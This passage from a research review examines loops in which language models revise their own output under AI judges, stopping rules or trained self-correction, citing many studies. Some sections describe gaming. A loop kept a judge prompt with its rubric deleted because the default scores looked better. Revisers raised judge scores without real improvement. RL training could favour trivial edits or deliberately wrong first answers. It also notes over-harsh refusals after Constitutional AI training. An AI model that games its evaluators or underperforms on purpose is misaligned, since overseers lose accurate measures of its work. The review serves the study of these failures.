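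The scoring program can also add errors. In another of Wahi's loops, one model revised a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to human ones. After one revision deleted the entire scoring rubric, the judge's replies no longer contained ratings, and the program filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. These default scores happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores had been. The average difference fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the loop kept the broken instructions until a person noticed.

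### Judges that answer first

Zhou found one effective defence, which was to make the judge write down its own answer before making the comparison. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it saw an answer and was only told to work out the problem for itself. Its own answers were right 97% of the time, so it had in effect produced a nearly complete answer key.

If the judge reaches its answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its rate of false acceptance therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, but the method gives little protection when the judge cannot do the task. When Qwen3-1.7B judged programs this way, the gap between approval and real success grew from 59 to 64 points. The method also does not apply directly to essays, which can be good in many ways.

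*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested the defence on newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight small Python programs in each of 12 rounds, and the two best-scoring programs from each round were the starting point for the next. Half of the score came from tests that the loop could use and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests measured whether the programs worked.

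One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. In two runs of 96 programs each, the judge gave 90 and 93 programs at least 0.8 out of 1, but those programs failed the hidden tests. The winning program wrongly merged the intervals from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, which do not touch. The judge found the line responsible, described what it did, and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. When the judge had to write its own program first, the number of failing programs that scored at least 0.8 fell to zero in both runs.

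On a second task, converting written durations, the defence increased the number of high-scoring programs that failed the hidden tests, from 37 and 41 in the two runs to 50 and 75. The judge's own program wrongly accepted badly formed durations. In one run, the final programs passed 66.7% of the hidden checks, the same as the judge's program. In the other, they recovered to 95.8%.

Gozel also asked possible judges to solve each task three times. Opus solved the interval task once, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time. As an ordinary judge, Haiku gave high scores to only 4 of 96 programs that failed. A generally stronger model can therefore be a worse judge of a particular task, which counts against a simple reading of the GPT-4 essay results. Opus's success after answering first may have been partly luck, since it solved the task only once in three attempts in the separate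 test. Gozel used only four small tasks, and on two of them the programs were correct from the first round, which left nothing to exploit.

### Rising scores without a human check

In *Vibe Patenting*, Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026) had a model draft patents and revise them using comments from a judge, which scored five qualities from 1 to 10. The average score of drafts from GPT-5.6 Sol's low-reasoning "Instant" setting rose from 5.43 to 6.71 by the fourth round. When the model received only a general request to improve the draft, the score reached 6.33, so about 70% of the gain did not depend on the judge's comments.

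A patent attorney separately rated 22 drafts. The table compares the judge's scores with the attorney's.

| Quality | Correlation | Judge's average minus attorney's |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 0.825 | +2.61 |
| Technical disclosure | 0.624 | +3.41 |
| Readiness to file | 0.207 | +1.57 |
| Claims | 0.103 | +0.06 |
| Resistance to an examiner's objections | 0.042 | +1.58 |

The judge overrated the figures but largely agreed with the attorney about which were better. Its average score for the claims, which define what a patent legally protects, was almost the same as the attorney's, but the two hardly agreed on which drafts had better claims. The correlation may be low partly because the scores varied little. The two scores for claims differed by only 0.32 points on average, so most drafts probably received similar scores from both. Even so, there is no good evidence that a higher score from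 this judge means better claims.

Koike-Akino and colleagues report no comparison of the attorney's ratings before and after revision. As they also warn, the experiment shows that revision raised the judge's score but not that it produced better patents.

In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put 30 research papers, mostly rejected ones, through five rounds of revision by a system that could run new experiments as well as rewrite the text. An AI reviewer with no memory of earlier versions guided most of the revisions and scored all of them. Its scores rose more when it guided the revisions than when the system got the same self-review prompt every round. As an independent check, a different AI reviewer, whose comments the system never saw, also scored the papers and gave later versions higher scores.

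AI reviewers may share the same errors, however. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. They also gave a model papers, each with an AI review, and asked it to rewrite them. The model ran no new experiments, yet the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. Some of the rewriting may have made the papers clearer, but it could not have strengthened their results. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) describes a related effect, in which a model asked to anticipate criticism changes a passage's claims and a reviewer prefers the new version, though the evidence is no stronger.

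Vats and colleagues partly answer this concern. With one of the models they tried, their reviewer's scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with human ratings. They also report that revision resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in experiments and presentation, but only 2 of 18 in the ideas. So few idea weaknesses may have been resolved because wording alone could not satisfy the reviewer, but it could also be because the system was instructed to keep each paper's central idea. Human reviewers would have to read the revised papers to settle the question.

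### Judges that can guide improvement

A judge model can exaggerate a real improvement. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a model rewrote code that a program had reconstructed from finished software. A person who did not know the study's hypotheses rated 20 pairs, and the average score for overall usefulness rose from 3.00 for the original code to 4.25 for the rewritten code. A judge model's scores showed a gap 2.8 times as large. The person and the judge each preferred the rewritten code in at least 18 of the 20 pairs. Their scores differed mainly on the original code, so the judge may have underrated the originals more than it overrated the revisions.

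Dividing a task into specific criteria can also make a judge more useful. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) split each request into yes-or-no requirements, such as whether a chart has a title. GPT-4o checked a smaller model's work against the requirements and commented on the failures, and the smaller model revised its work for three rounds. On software projects, the share of requirements met rose from 48.5% to 61.9%. On difficult instructions with many constraints, 95% of the loop's answers met every constraint, compared with 72% when the smaller model answered in one attempt.

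Narrow questions probably leave less room for error, because a model cannot make up for a missing title with more elegant writing elsewhere. The comments also mattered, as the average for charts was 59.9 out of 100 when the reviser received them and 54.3 when it received only the scores. However, the loop's own judge scored the charts, so the gains are not independent evidence of quality. The same is true of a test of reasoning and planning, on which the average rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5.

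The software results also show that a list of criteria can miss whether a project is finished. The share of requirements met rose, while the share of projects the system completely solved fell from 3.64% to 1.82%. The fall could easily be chance, since these figures are consistent with a change from two projects to one out of 55. But there is no sign that meeting more requirements led to more finished projects.

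Human experts accepted proofs from Shao and colleagues' loop, which is stronger evidence. A proof also gives a trained critic specific steps to check. On more open tasks, *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) found that experts most often considered a response finished when a model had revised it using a critique, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper recommends revising only responses that fall below a usable standard. This recommendation fits the quality-plus-error model, in which early repairs bring most of the real benefit.

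### What separates improvement from pleasing the judge

Real improvement is more likely when the judge can detect the faults that matter and the reviser cannot raise the score without fixing them. Both conditions depend on the task and the information the judge has, as well as on the model's capability. When GPT-4 judged its own translation, it left the meaning of the sentence about mice reversed, but it corrected the error when the feedback drew on a reference translation. A stronger model without the reference might still overlook the error.

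A judge that agrees with people before revision is not necessarily safe to use in a loop. GPT-3.5 scored the original essays much as the human raters did, and its scores diverged only after revision began. A judge may rank ordinary drafts well but misjudge the changes that a reviser learns to make. The more relevant test is whether the judge and independent readers agree about the difference between earlier and later versions of the same text.

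This test requires outside ratings of a sample of first, middle and final versions, from raters who don't know which is which. If the ratings level off while the judge's score keeps rising, the loop should stop earlier or use a different judge. If both rise, the revisions are probably helping, even if the judge's scores overstate the improvement. The raters also need to look for damage that the judge does not score, as with the toxic tweets. Without this comparison, a gain like the one in the patent experiment could come from better drafting, a larger error in the judge's score, or both.

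## Records of many rounds of revision without a judge

Some of the decline in GPT-3.5's essays might have happened even without a judge. Other studies have followed texts through many rounds of revision in which the model gets only the latest version and an instruction such as "improve this". Researchers may score the versions afterwards, but the scores don't affect the revisions.

### How quickly the changes shrink

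Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a machine learning conference ten times each. They measured the change in each round by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version. With the model's default settings, the average change after t earlier revisions was close to:

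Δₜ = 0.0585e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

By this formula, the first revision changes about 6.6% of the text, the second 3.0%, the third 1.6% and the sixth 0.8%. The gap between the share of text changed and its floor of 0.7% shrinks by about 60% each round.

Wu and colleagues define a soft fixed point as the point at which two revisions in a row each change less than 2% of the text by edit distance and alter its word count by less than 3%. All 50 abstracts reached one, after 2.4 revisions on average. An exact fixed point is a version that the model returns unchanged. With the default settings, 94% of the abstracts reached an exact fixed point at some stage, but 44% still changed in the tenth round, so an unchanged version is not necessarily final. When the researchers removed nearly all the randomness from the model's choice of words, only 8% changed in the tenth round. Most of the change that persists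 in late rounds therefore seems to be random variation.

The experiment made it easy for the text to settle, because the abstracts were already published and GPT-5.5 had instructions to keep any sentence that was already optimal and avoid unnecessary paraphrasing. There was no comparison without these instructions, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the result.

### Why settling is not improvement

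A fixed point is a text that a particular model, given a particular prompt, no longer changes. If the model cannot recognise that a statement is false, it can leave that statement unchanged just as it would a true one. A program that replaced every abstract with the same sentence would converge after a single round. Edit distance does not measure changes in meaning, since adding the word "not" can reverse a claim while changing only a few characters.

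Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the original, first revision and tenth revision of ten abstracts. It picked the tenth revision every time and judged that the meaning had been preserved. The average conciseness score it gave rose from 3.9 for the originals to 4.2 after one revision and 5.0 after ten, although most of the editing happened early. No human expert checked the abstracts, so the scores could partly reflect a bias toward the style that models produce.

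Paraphrasing shows more clearly that a text can settle without getting better. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase their own output for 15 rounds. The models tended to alternate between two similar versions, and did the same when told to polish the text. In one example, a person had written that the filibuster prevents 51 senators "from steamrolling the opposition". GPT-4o mini's versions lost the image of steamrolling and ended up alternating between "dominating the minority" and "overpowering the minority".

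How soon a text settles also depends on how the model chooses its words. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, ran 50 rounds of rephrasing. Models soon began repeating sentences when they always chose the most probable next word, but produced many more new ones when the choice included some randomness.

### Ideas, code and mathematics

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, compared types of task over 12 turns, including the first answer. They gave four models 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, code and mathematics. Some instructions were vague, such as "improve it", and others specified a goal. From the second turn on, the model received its previous answer and the instruction, but not the original task.

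When models revised ideas, most of the useful change came early. Asked for a scientific idea about ocean currents, Claude Sonnet 4 first proposed swarms of tiny sensors to follow the currents. After repeated requests to make the idea "more novel and surprising", it proposed engineered plankton, then quantum-entangled organisms, and finally described the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the first idea 6 out of 10 for originality and 5 for feasibility. Its originality rating rose to 9 by the third turn and stayed there, while its feasibility rating fell to 1. Llama 3.1 8B had the opposite problem, which Javaji and colleagues call stagnation. Under the same instruction, its final answers were on average 16 times as long as its first ones, but only about 8% of their phrases were new.

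In coding, the stronger models did best on their first answer. Claude passed the tests on up to 90% of tasks at first, but pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. Under vague instructions its programs grew more than 40-fold, which Javaji and colleagues call over-engineering. The missing task description probably explains part of the fall, because a model that no longer has the requirements can easily violate one. But programs can also get worse while still passing. In one run, Llama's program for labelling a chart passed in 10 of 12 turns, yet Gemini's rating of how well it suited the simple problem fell from 7 to 2 after one revision.

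Mathematics was the exception. Most of the newly correct answers appeared in turns 8 to 12. The usual failure was flawed anchoring, in which a model kept a mistaken line of reasoning and defended it. Asking the model to elaborate on each step worked best, and with this instruction Llama 3.1 8B had reportedly solved 82% of the problems by the last turn. That figure is hard to believe, because the model is small, the problems were difficult, and only about 1% of the phrases in its last answers were new. The answers were graded by a language model that was given the solutions, so lenient grading may account for some of the gain.

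Vague requests can still help when a draft has obvious room for improvement. Woolf (2025) had Claude write a program to search a million random numbers, then repeatedly replied "write better code." According to Willison's *Can LLMs write better code*, Claude found ways to make the program faster, but it sometimes introduced bugs and often made the code more verbose.

### Security flaws in revised code

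*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* started with ten C and Java programs that had passed expert review and several automatic checks. GPT-4o produced 400 versions of them over ten rounds, and the researchers found 387 distinct flaws in those versions. The average rose from 2.1 flaws per program in the earliest rounds to 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three.

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with 24 Python and Java programs. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the 96 series of revisions ended with more flaws than they started with. The table combines the two studies' GPT-4o results.

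| Instruction | Flaws found, 2025 study | Of these, critical | Series that ended with more flaws, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 | 52.8% |
| Make the code more efficient | 124 | 37 | 38.2% |
| Improve the code (no stated goal) | 67 | 14 | 44.5% |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 | 28.6% |

Some of these flaws came from doing what the instruction asked. New features need new code, in which a human programmer could also make mistakes, and neither study compared the model with programmers making the same changes. When asked to make code more efficient, GPT-4o sometimes removed safety checks that took time to run. The results from the vague instruction are more informative because it did not require any particular change. With that instruction, one program that accessed a database had lost its protection against malicious input by the second round.

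The programs in the 2025 study started with no known flaws, so the count could only rise at first, just as accuracy falls in the constant-rate model when it starts above its limit. A percentage increase can't be calculated from zero, so the study's headline figure, a 37.6% increase in critical flaws after five rounds, cannot use the original programs as its baseline.

*Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) started with less secure code and got the opposite result. Between a quarter and a third of the models' first programs had flaws. Three rounds of reflection and correction raised the share of secure programs by 6.0, 1.7 and 1.0 percentage points. In the first round, one model repaired nearly 8% of its programs and introduced flaws into fewer than 1%.

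Results with other models were also less alarming. When Chen and colleagues counted only serious flaws, 10.5% of series got worse with GPT-5 Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. These percentages are not comparable with the 43.7% for GPT-4o, which includes minor flaws. The average number of serious flaws fell slightly for Claude and DeepSeek. An automatic scanner can also miss damage. In one case, a model asked to simplify a program deleted the function that checked users' input, and the scanner reported no new flaws.

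### Lost detail and lost voice

Repeated rewriting can remove facts even when the model isn't asked to improve the text. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased clinical notes five times, each time from its previous version. Programs trained on later versions were worse at assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on fine detail. They predicted whether a patient would return to hospital about as well as programs trained on earlier versions, so a test that requires only the gist of a note would not have revealed the loss.

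*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured such losses with pairs of edits in which the second should undo the first. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into files by type of expense and then merged them again. The table shows the percentage of the original content that matched.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
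|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

Gemini's losses slowed down, since losing 3.2% of what remained with every pair of edits would have left it at about 72%. The losses also depended heavily on the material, and most of the 19 models tested preserved Python programs almost perfectly. These were demanding edits to long documents, so polishing a paragraph may do less damage.

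The best evidence on voice comes from single revisions. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their essays after comments from an expert, and three models revised the same first drafts with the same comments. The models changed the meaning more than the students did, and mostly in the same direction, while the students' small changes varied in direction. The models also replaced personal language with a more formal style. In one essay, the student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for such cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason.

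### Two explanations of drift

One explanation is that each revision pulls the text toward the model's usual style. If so, the changes should point in a common direction and shrink as the text approaches that style. A good draft already in that style should barely change, while an equally good draft in an unusual style should lose what makes it unusual. The student essays fit this explanation well. Wang and colleagues also found that paraphrases became more predictable with each round, even to a model that had not written them, which fits too. However, they chose the most probable of ten candidates in every round, which favours predictable text anyway.

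The other explanation is that models change a text because they are told to improve it, whether or not it needs changing. If so, a model should keep changing a good draft, whatever its style, for as long as the instruction is repeated, and should mostly stop if it is allowed to leave the draft alone. For example, in one set-up for correcting Chinese text in *CLFEC* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 made more than one edit per 100 characters in passages that contained no errors.

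The demand for change also explains the 40-fold growth of Claude's programs better than a pull toward the model's usual style does. Claude wrote the first version itself, so that version was presumably already close to how it usually solves the problem, and the pull should have changed it little. But models may have a different usual style for text that follows the words "improve it", and a pull toward that style could look much like a demand for change.

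The request and the model's own habits may both cause unnecessary changes in the same revision. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) asked models to repair small, known faults in programs and found that adding "keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request cut unnecessary editing by about a third. This suggests that the plain request had invited some of the changes. The rest could come from the models' habits or from their failure to follow the added instruction.

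Telling a model that it may leave things alone may therefore not be enough to protect a good draft in an unusual style. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked models for only the necessary corrections, the models still removed between 31% and 56% of the pronouns in the students' writing.

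## Trials of changed loops and of training models to revise

A prompt can require a model to check a draft before changing anything. Liu and Meng tested this verify-first approach on GPT-4o mini in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*. Ordinary self-correction lowered the model's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, while the verify-first prompt raised it by 0.2 points and reduced the corruption rate from 2% to zero.

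If the 2% applies to each round, a single round could lower accuracy by at most two points, so the original loss must have built up over at least four rounds. With the new prompt, no right answers ended up wrong, so the repairs added only 0.2 points in total. The first drafts were almost as accurate and took less computation.

Liu and Meng tested self-correction on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of yes-or-no questions. It raised accuracy by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, made no difference for o4-mini, and lowered accuracy for GPT-5 and four other models. That is eight models, but Liu and Meng give the total as seven, so one of their counts must be wrong.

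They use the break-even condition to decide when a loop should run. They also report a simpler threshold, since only models with corruption rates below about 0.5% avoided a loss. This threshold probably doesn't hold more widely, because Yang and colleagues measured an accuracy gain for Llama3-8B on GSM8K despite a much higher corruption rate.

### Keeping the first draft unless a check fails

A check before revision prevents some repairs as well as some damage. Take a loop with a correction rate of 20% and a corruption rate of 2%, and add a check that passes 60% of the wrong drafts and 10% of the right ones to the reviser. If the reviser handles those drafts as it did before, 1,000 answers turn out as follows:

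| Initial accuracy | Drafts revised | Repaired | Spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | All | 100 | 10 | +90 |
| 50% | Only those flagged | 60 | 1 | +59 |
| 95% | All | 10 | 19 | −9 |
| 95% | Only those flagged | 6 | 2 | +4 |

The same check costs the weaker model 31 right answers and saves the stronger one 13.

*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) tested a related safeguard, which restores the previous version if the estimated error score rises clearly after a revision. The system estimates how serious a draft's errors are by comparing five fresh solutions, asking GPT-4 how confident it is in each step, and checking that each step follows from the one before. The loop stops if the score barely changes, or after three rounds at most.

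On 440 reasoning tasks, accuracy was 58.4% without correction, 70.3% with Self-Refine and 79.8% with the full system. Finding errors mattered more than undoing bad revisions, since accuracy fell to 72.4% without the error detector but only to 77.1% without the step that restores earlier versions.

The tasks suited the system because 360 of them contained a planted error of one of the three kinds it looks for. On MATH, which has no planted errors, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 59.6%, compared with 55.2% for Self-Refine. Wu, Liu and Shu also report that restoring earlier versions nearly halved the "overshoot rate", from 15.6% to 8.2%, but this rate counts increases in the system's own error score, not correct answers that became wrong. The safeguard also takes a lot of computation. A draft and three revisions can require 20 fresh solutions, while the voting method in the comparison used five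 and scored 67.5%.

### When to stop

The loop in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) used a more reliable score. A program scored zero if it failed its tests, and otherwise scored higher the less time and memory it used, up to a maximum of 1. The loop always kept the best program so far, so the kept program's score could not fall.

Let x be the best score so far, β the value in dollars of raising it from 0 to 1, and c the cost of a round. Another round is worthwhile as long as:

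β × (expected rise in the score, starting from x) > c

A round with Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about one cent. If a perfect program were worth ten cents, another round would have to raise the score by more than 0.1 on average to be worth running. Hammar and colleagues proved that if the expected rise shrinks as the score improves, and a better program never leads to a worse expected result, the best policy is to stop once the score reaches a single threshold that is the same for every round.

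They estimated these rises from ten rounds of revision on 50 tasks. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost kept growing steadily. On 50 other tasks, the threshold rule balanced score and cost better than any fixed number of rounds from one to six, for all three models and all four values of β. Keeping the best program already prevents revision from making the result worse, so the rule only saves money. If an unreliable judge replaced the tests, the loop could stop at an overrated draft and keep it.

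The threshold rule also continues longest with programs that still fail, since on average they have the most to gain, but more rounds do not help some of them. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* followed GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through ten repair attempts, and 53% of the total improvement came in the first. For about 38% of the programs they never repaired, the models returned the same wrong program every time, and this rose to about 49% when the context included the full history of revisions. Including the history did not raise the repair rate overall, and it lowered the rate by 7.5 points on a set of competition problems. Stopping when a program repeats would avoid many of these rounds at little risk.

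Other rules consider only how much the output changes. Wu and colleagues, who had GPT-5.5 revise conference abstracts, suggest stopping once edit distance and length level off. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) describes a similar rule for groups of models, and notes that a loop also has to select which earlier version to return. These rules take little compute but ignore quality. In Liu and Meng's trial, a stopping rule based on asking the model how confident it was halted harmful revision, but the asking itself lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

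### Tests and fresh attempts

In *Feedback Over Form* (2026), a Llama model with 3 billion parameters solved an average of 76.6 of the 164 HumanEval tasks in one attempt. When it could revise its programs after seeing the results of running them, it averaged 94.0. On a second set of 427 tasks, the average rose from 255.8 to 286.2.

These gains include the benefit of a second attempt. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared repair with fresh attempts on an equal budget, also in small code models. The fresh attempts, made without seeing the earlier program or its test results, did better. Test feedback seems to have made little difference to a model with 7 billion parameters, and it harmed smaller ones. Tests are still useful for choosing which fresh attempt to keep.

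Repair does better with more capable models. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) gave four models either up to five rounds of repair with error messages or five independent attempts at each HumanEval task. For the three stronger models, repair solved at least as many tasks as independent attempts did. Repair also used 11% to 54% fewer tokens across the four models, probably in part because it could end early, while the other method always produced five programs. The independent attempts also used more randomness, so feedback was not the only difference.

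How well revision works also depends on the kind of error. The models in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) often fixed syntax errors and crashes quickly but struggled with faulty logic. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 kept improving over several rounds, while the others soon levelled off. According to *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026), earlier research found that repair can do worse than repeated sampling on competitive programming, where the main obstacle is understanding the problem. A repair may preserve a misreading that a fresh attempt could avoid.

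Feedback also varies in how much it reveals about an error. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) attributes the value of a failed test to the counterexample it supplies, not to the model's second look at the program. But a counterexample may not show which line is wrong. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes FLARE, a system that adds a small model that estimates, before the revision begins, which lines are most likely to be wrong.

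*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* found that a failed program was 36 times as likely to recover if another first attempt at the same task had already passed. In those cases, a user who had made several attempts would already have a working program, so repair seems less valuable than its success rate suggests.

### A different critic

Fewer trials have replaced the critic. *Feedback Over Form* tested a loop in which a Qwen model wrote the program and Llama revised it. The result, 93.6 tasks, was almost the same as when Llama did both. However, the feedback came from running the program in both cases, so the trial changed the writer but not the critic. Cupiał and colleagues' comparison remains more informative. They found that the best available critic usually helped much more than the model's own comments.

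An outside critic requires extra model calls. *CoRefine* (2026) cites a system with dedicated critic agents that improved accuracy by 12% to 18%, but describes the extra calls as expensive.

Some of the benefit might be available without a second model. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models flagged more errors in a claim when the prompt presented it as someone else's. Changing the attribution worked better than telling the model to distrust itself or repeating the claim. The experiment used about 30 tasks per setting, all with an error that the model had missed in an ordinary check. Because every task contained an error, the experiment could not measure how many sound claims the model would start to reject.

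False alarms are a problem for separate critics too. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), language models taught a student model as it worked on mathematics, debugging and brain teasers. The student got 43% right on its own. The teacher models interrupted often and early, even when the student was heading for a right answer, while human teachers waited longer. The models' help was only moderately useful.

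### The revision stage of Constitutional AI

Developers can also use a loop's output to train a model, which then needs no loop when people use it. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, did this at Anthropic to make an assistant less harmful. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The loop then had three steps:

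1. The model criticised its answer according to one of 16 written principles, chosen at random.
2. It rewrote the answer to remove the harmful content.
3. It repeated both steps with another randomly chosen principle, until there were four revisions.

In one example, a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. In its critique, the model called getting into the wifi an invasion of privacy, and it then revised its answer to advise against it. Bai and colleagues collected revisions for 182,831 prompts and trained a new model on the revisions from all four rounds, along with ordinary helpful answers.

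Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with a preference model, a program trained to predict which response people would choose. The harmlessness score rose with every revision, while the helpfulness score fell. Some of that fall was intended, because the prompts asked for harmful things, such as help breaking into a network, and a refusal is less helpful to the person asking. When Bai and colleagues read the answers, they found that the first revision had removed most of the harm and the benefit of later ones was less obvious. They also warn that the preference model is less reliable at high scores, so the later gains may be partly scoring error.

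The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were still generally less harmful. Skipping the critique made revisions worse for small models but hardly changed them for large ones. A likely reason is that the request to revise already named the kinds of content to remove, so a capable model didn't need the critique.

People who compared the models' outputs found a similar trade-off. The trained model was less harmful than the purely helpful model, but also less helpful. A later stage used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that earn a higher reward. An AI judge supplied the ratings for harmlessness. Too much of this training made the model overly harsh or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts.

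### Training on two attempts

Constitutional AI teaches a model to write first drafts that resemble its revisions. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) instead trained models to revise, using a method called SCoRe. The model answers a problem, is told to correct any errors there might be, and answers again. An answer key determines the rewards during training but isn't used afterwards.

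Kumar and colleagues first tried simpler methods that train the model to imitate stored records of revision. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, in percent. The two rates are calculated from the shares of repaired and spoiled problems that Kumar and colleagues report.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
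| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| Records of successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 | 35.4 |
| The same, plus right answers left right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |

Training the model only on successful corrections made it change more right answers to wrong ones. Every training example showed a wrong answer becoming right, so none showed the model when to leave an answer alone. Adding examples of right answers that stayed right prevented most of the damage but also halved the rate at which the model corrected wrong answers.

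Stored records also become outdated during training, because the model's first answers change and it no longer makes the mistakes in the records. In one test, a model trained on paired answers got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers but worse at correcting its own. SCoRe therefore has the model produce new pairs of attempts throughout training. On code, a model trained on stored pairs repaired another model's programs almost as well as one trained with SCoRe (59.8% against 60.6%). When the models revised their own programs, the model trained on stored pairs lost 1.8 points and the SCoRe model gained 12.2.

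Fresh attempts do not prevent trivial edits. A model can do equally well on the training problems by writing the best first answer it can and then changing almost nothing. Ordinary reinforcement learning settled on that strategy. SCoRe discourages it in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift from those it gave before training, so any improvement has to come from revision. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward, apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, is:

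r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

If α = 2, for example, a wrong answer that becomes right earns 3, a right answer that stays right earns 2, two wrong answers earn 0, and a right answer that becomes wrong earns −1. A cosmetic edit earns no bonus because it doesn't change whether the answer is right.

Taken literally, this formula gives the highest reward to a deliberately wrong first answer followed by a right one. The penalty for drifting should discourage that, and there is little sign of it in the results. SCoRe's first answers on MATH were right 60.0% of the time, compared with 61.8% after training on single answers. The gain from revision fell from 4.4 points to 2.6 without the bonus, and to 2.2 without the first stage.

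Kumar and colleagues report a 15.6-point improvement on MATH. Revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Of the improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. Self-Refine, which involves no training, reduced the loss to 1.0 point, so much of the original loss came from the prompt. On HumanEval, where the model was Gemini 1.0 Pro, training did more to increase corrections, which rose from 7.9% to 15.2% of all problems.

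Trained revision combined with voting also did better than voting alone. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, voting on 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision, so later rounds might not help as much.

### Models that check themselves while reasoning

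Later work moved revision inside a single response. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced S²R, which trains a model first on examples of checking and correcting its work as it goes, then with reinforcement learning. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, the S²R results show that reinforcement learning, not imitation, makes self-correction usable, which agrees with Kumar and colleagues. The same paper describes ReVISE, a 2025 method that trains a model to verify its own answers. ReVISE's developers found that refinement still made the output worse under some conditions.

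Reasoning models can draft, check and revise before they give an answer. *Self-Correction Bench* suggests that the training data explain why other models do this poorly. When people write example answers for training, they rarely include a mistake and its correction. Reinforcement learning rewards the final answer, so it can also reward a correction that leads to it.

Stav and colleagues suggest that such checking may be one reason for Gemini Pro's small gains, along with its high starting scores. High starting scores cannot explain its result on Humanity's Last Exam, where only 34.2% of its first answers were right. Revision corrected 10.6% of all items and spoiled 9.3%, a corruption rate of about 27%. So even a model that reasons before answering can lose many right answers when asked to revise them. Liu and Meng's results for OpenAI's reasoning models were also mixed.

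### When a loop's errors become training data

A bad revision normally affects one output, but it can affect many later ones if it becomes training data. Training on records can do harm even when they end in a right answer, as it did with Kumar and colleagues' records of successful corrections. In Zhou's experiment, which used no answer key, training a model on answers it had accepted raised its approval of answers but not its accuracy.

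*Self-Training Large Language Models for Improved Visual Program Synthesis With Visual Reinforcement* (2024) trained a model on programs it had written to answer questions about images. The first round of training improved the programs, but further rounds made them worse. Some programs had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, and rewarding them taught the model to repeat that reasoning.

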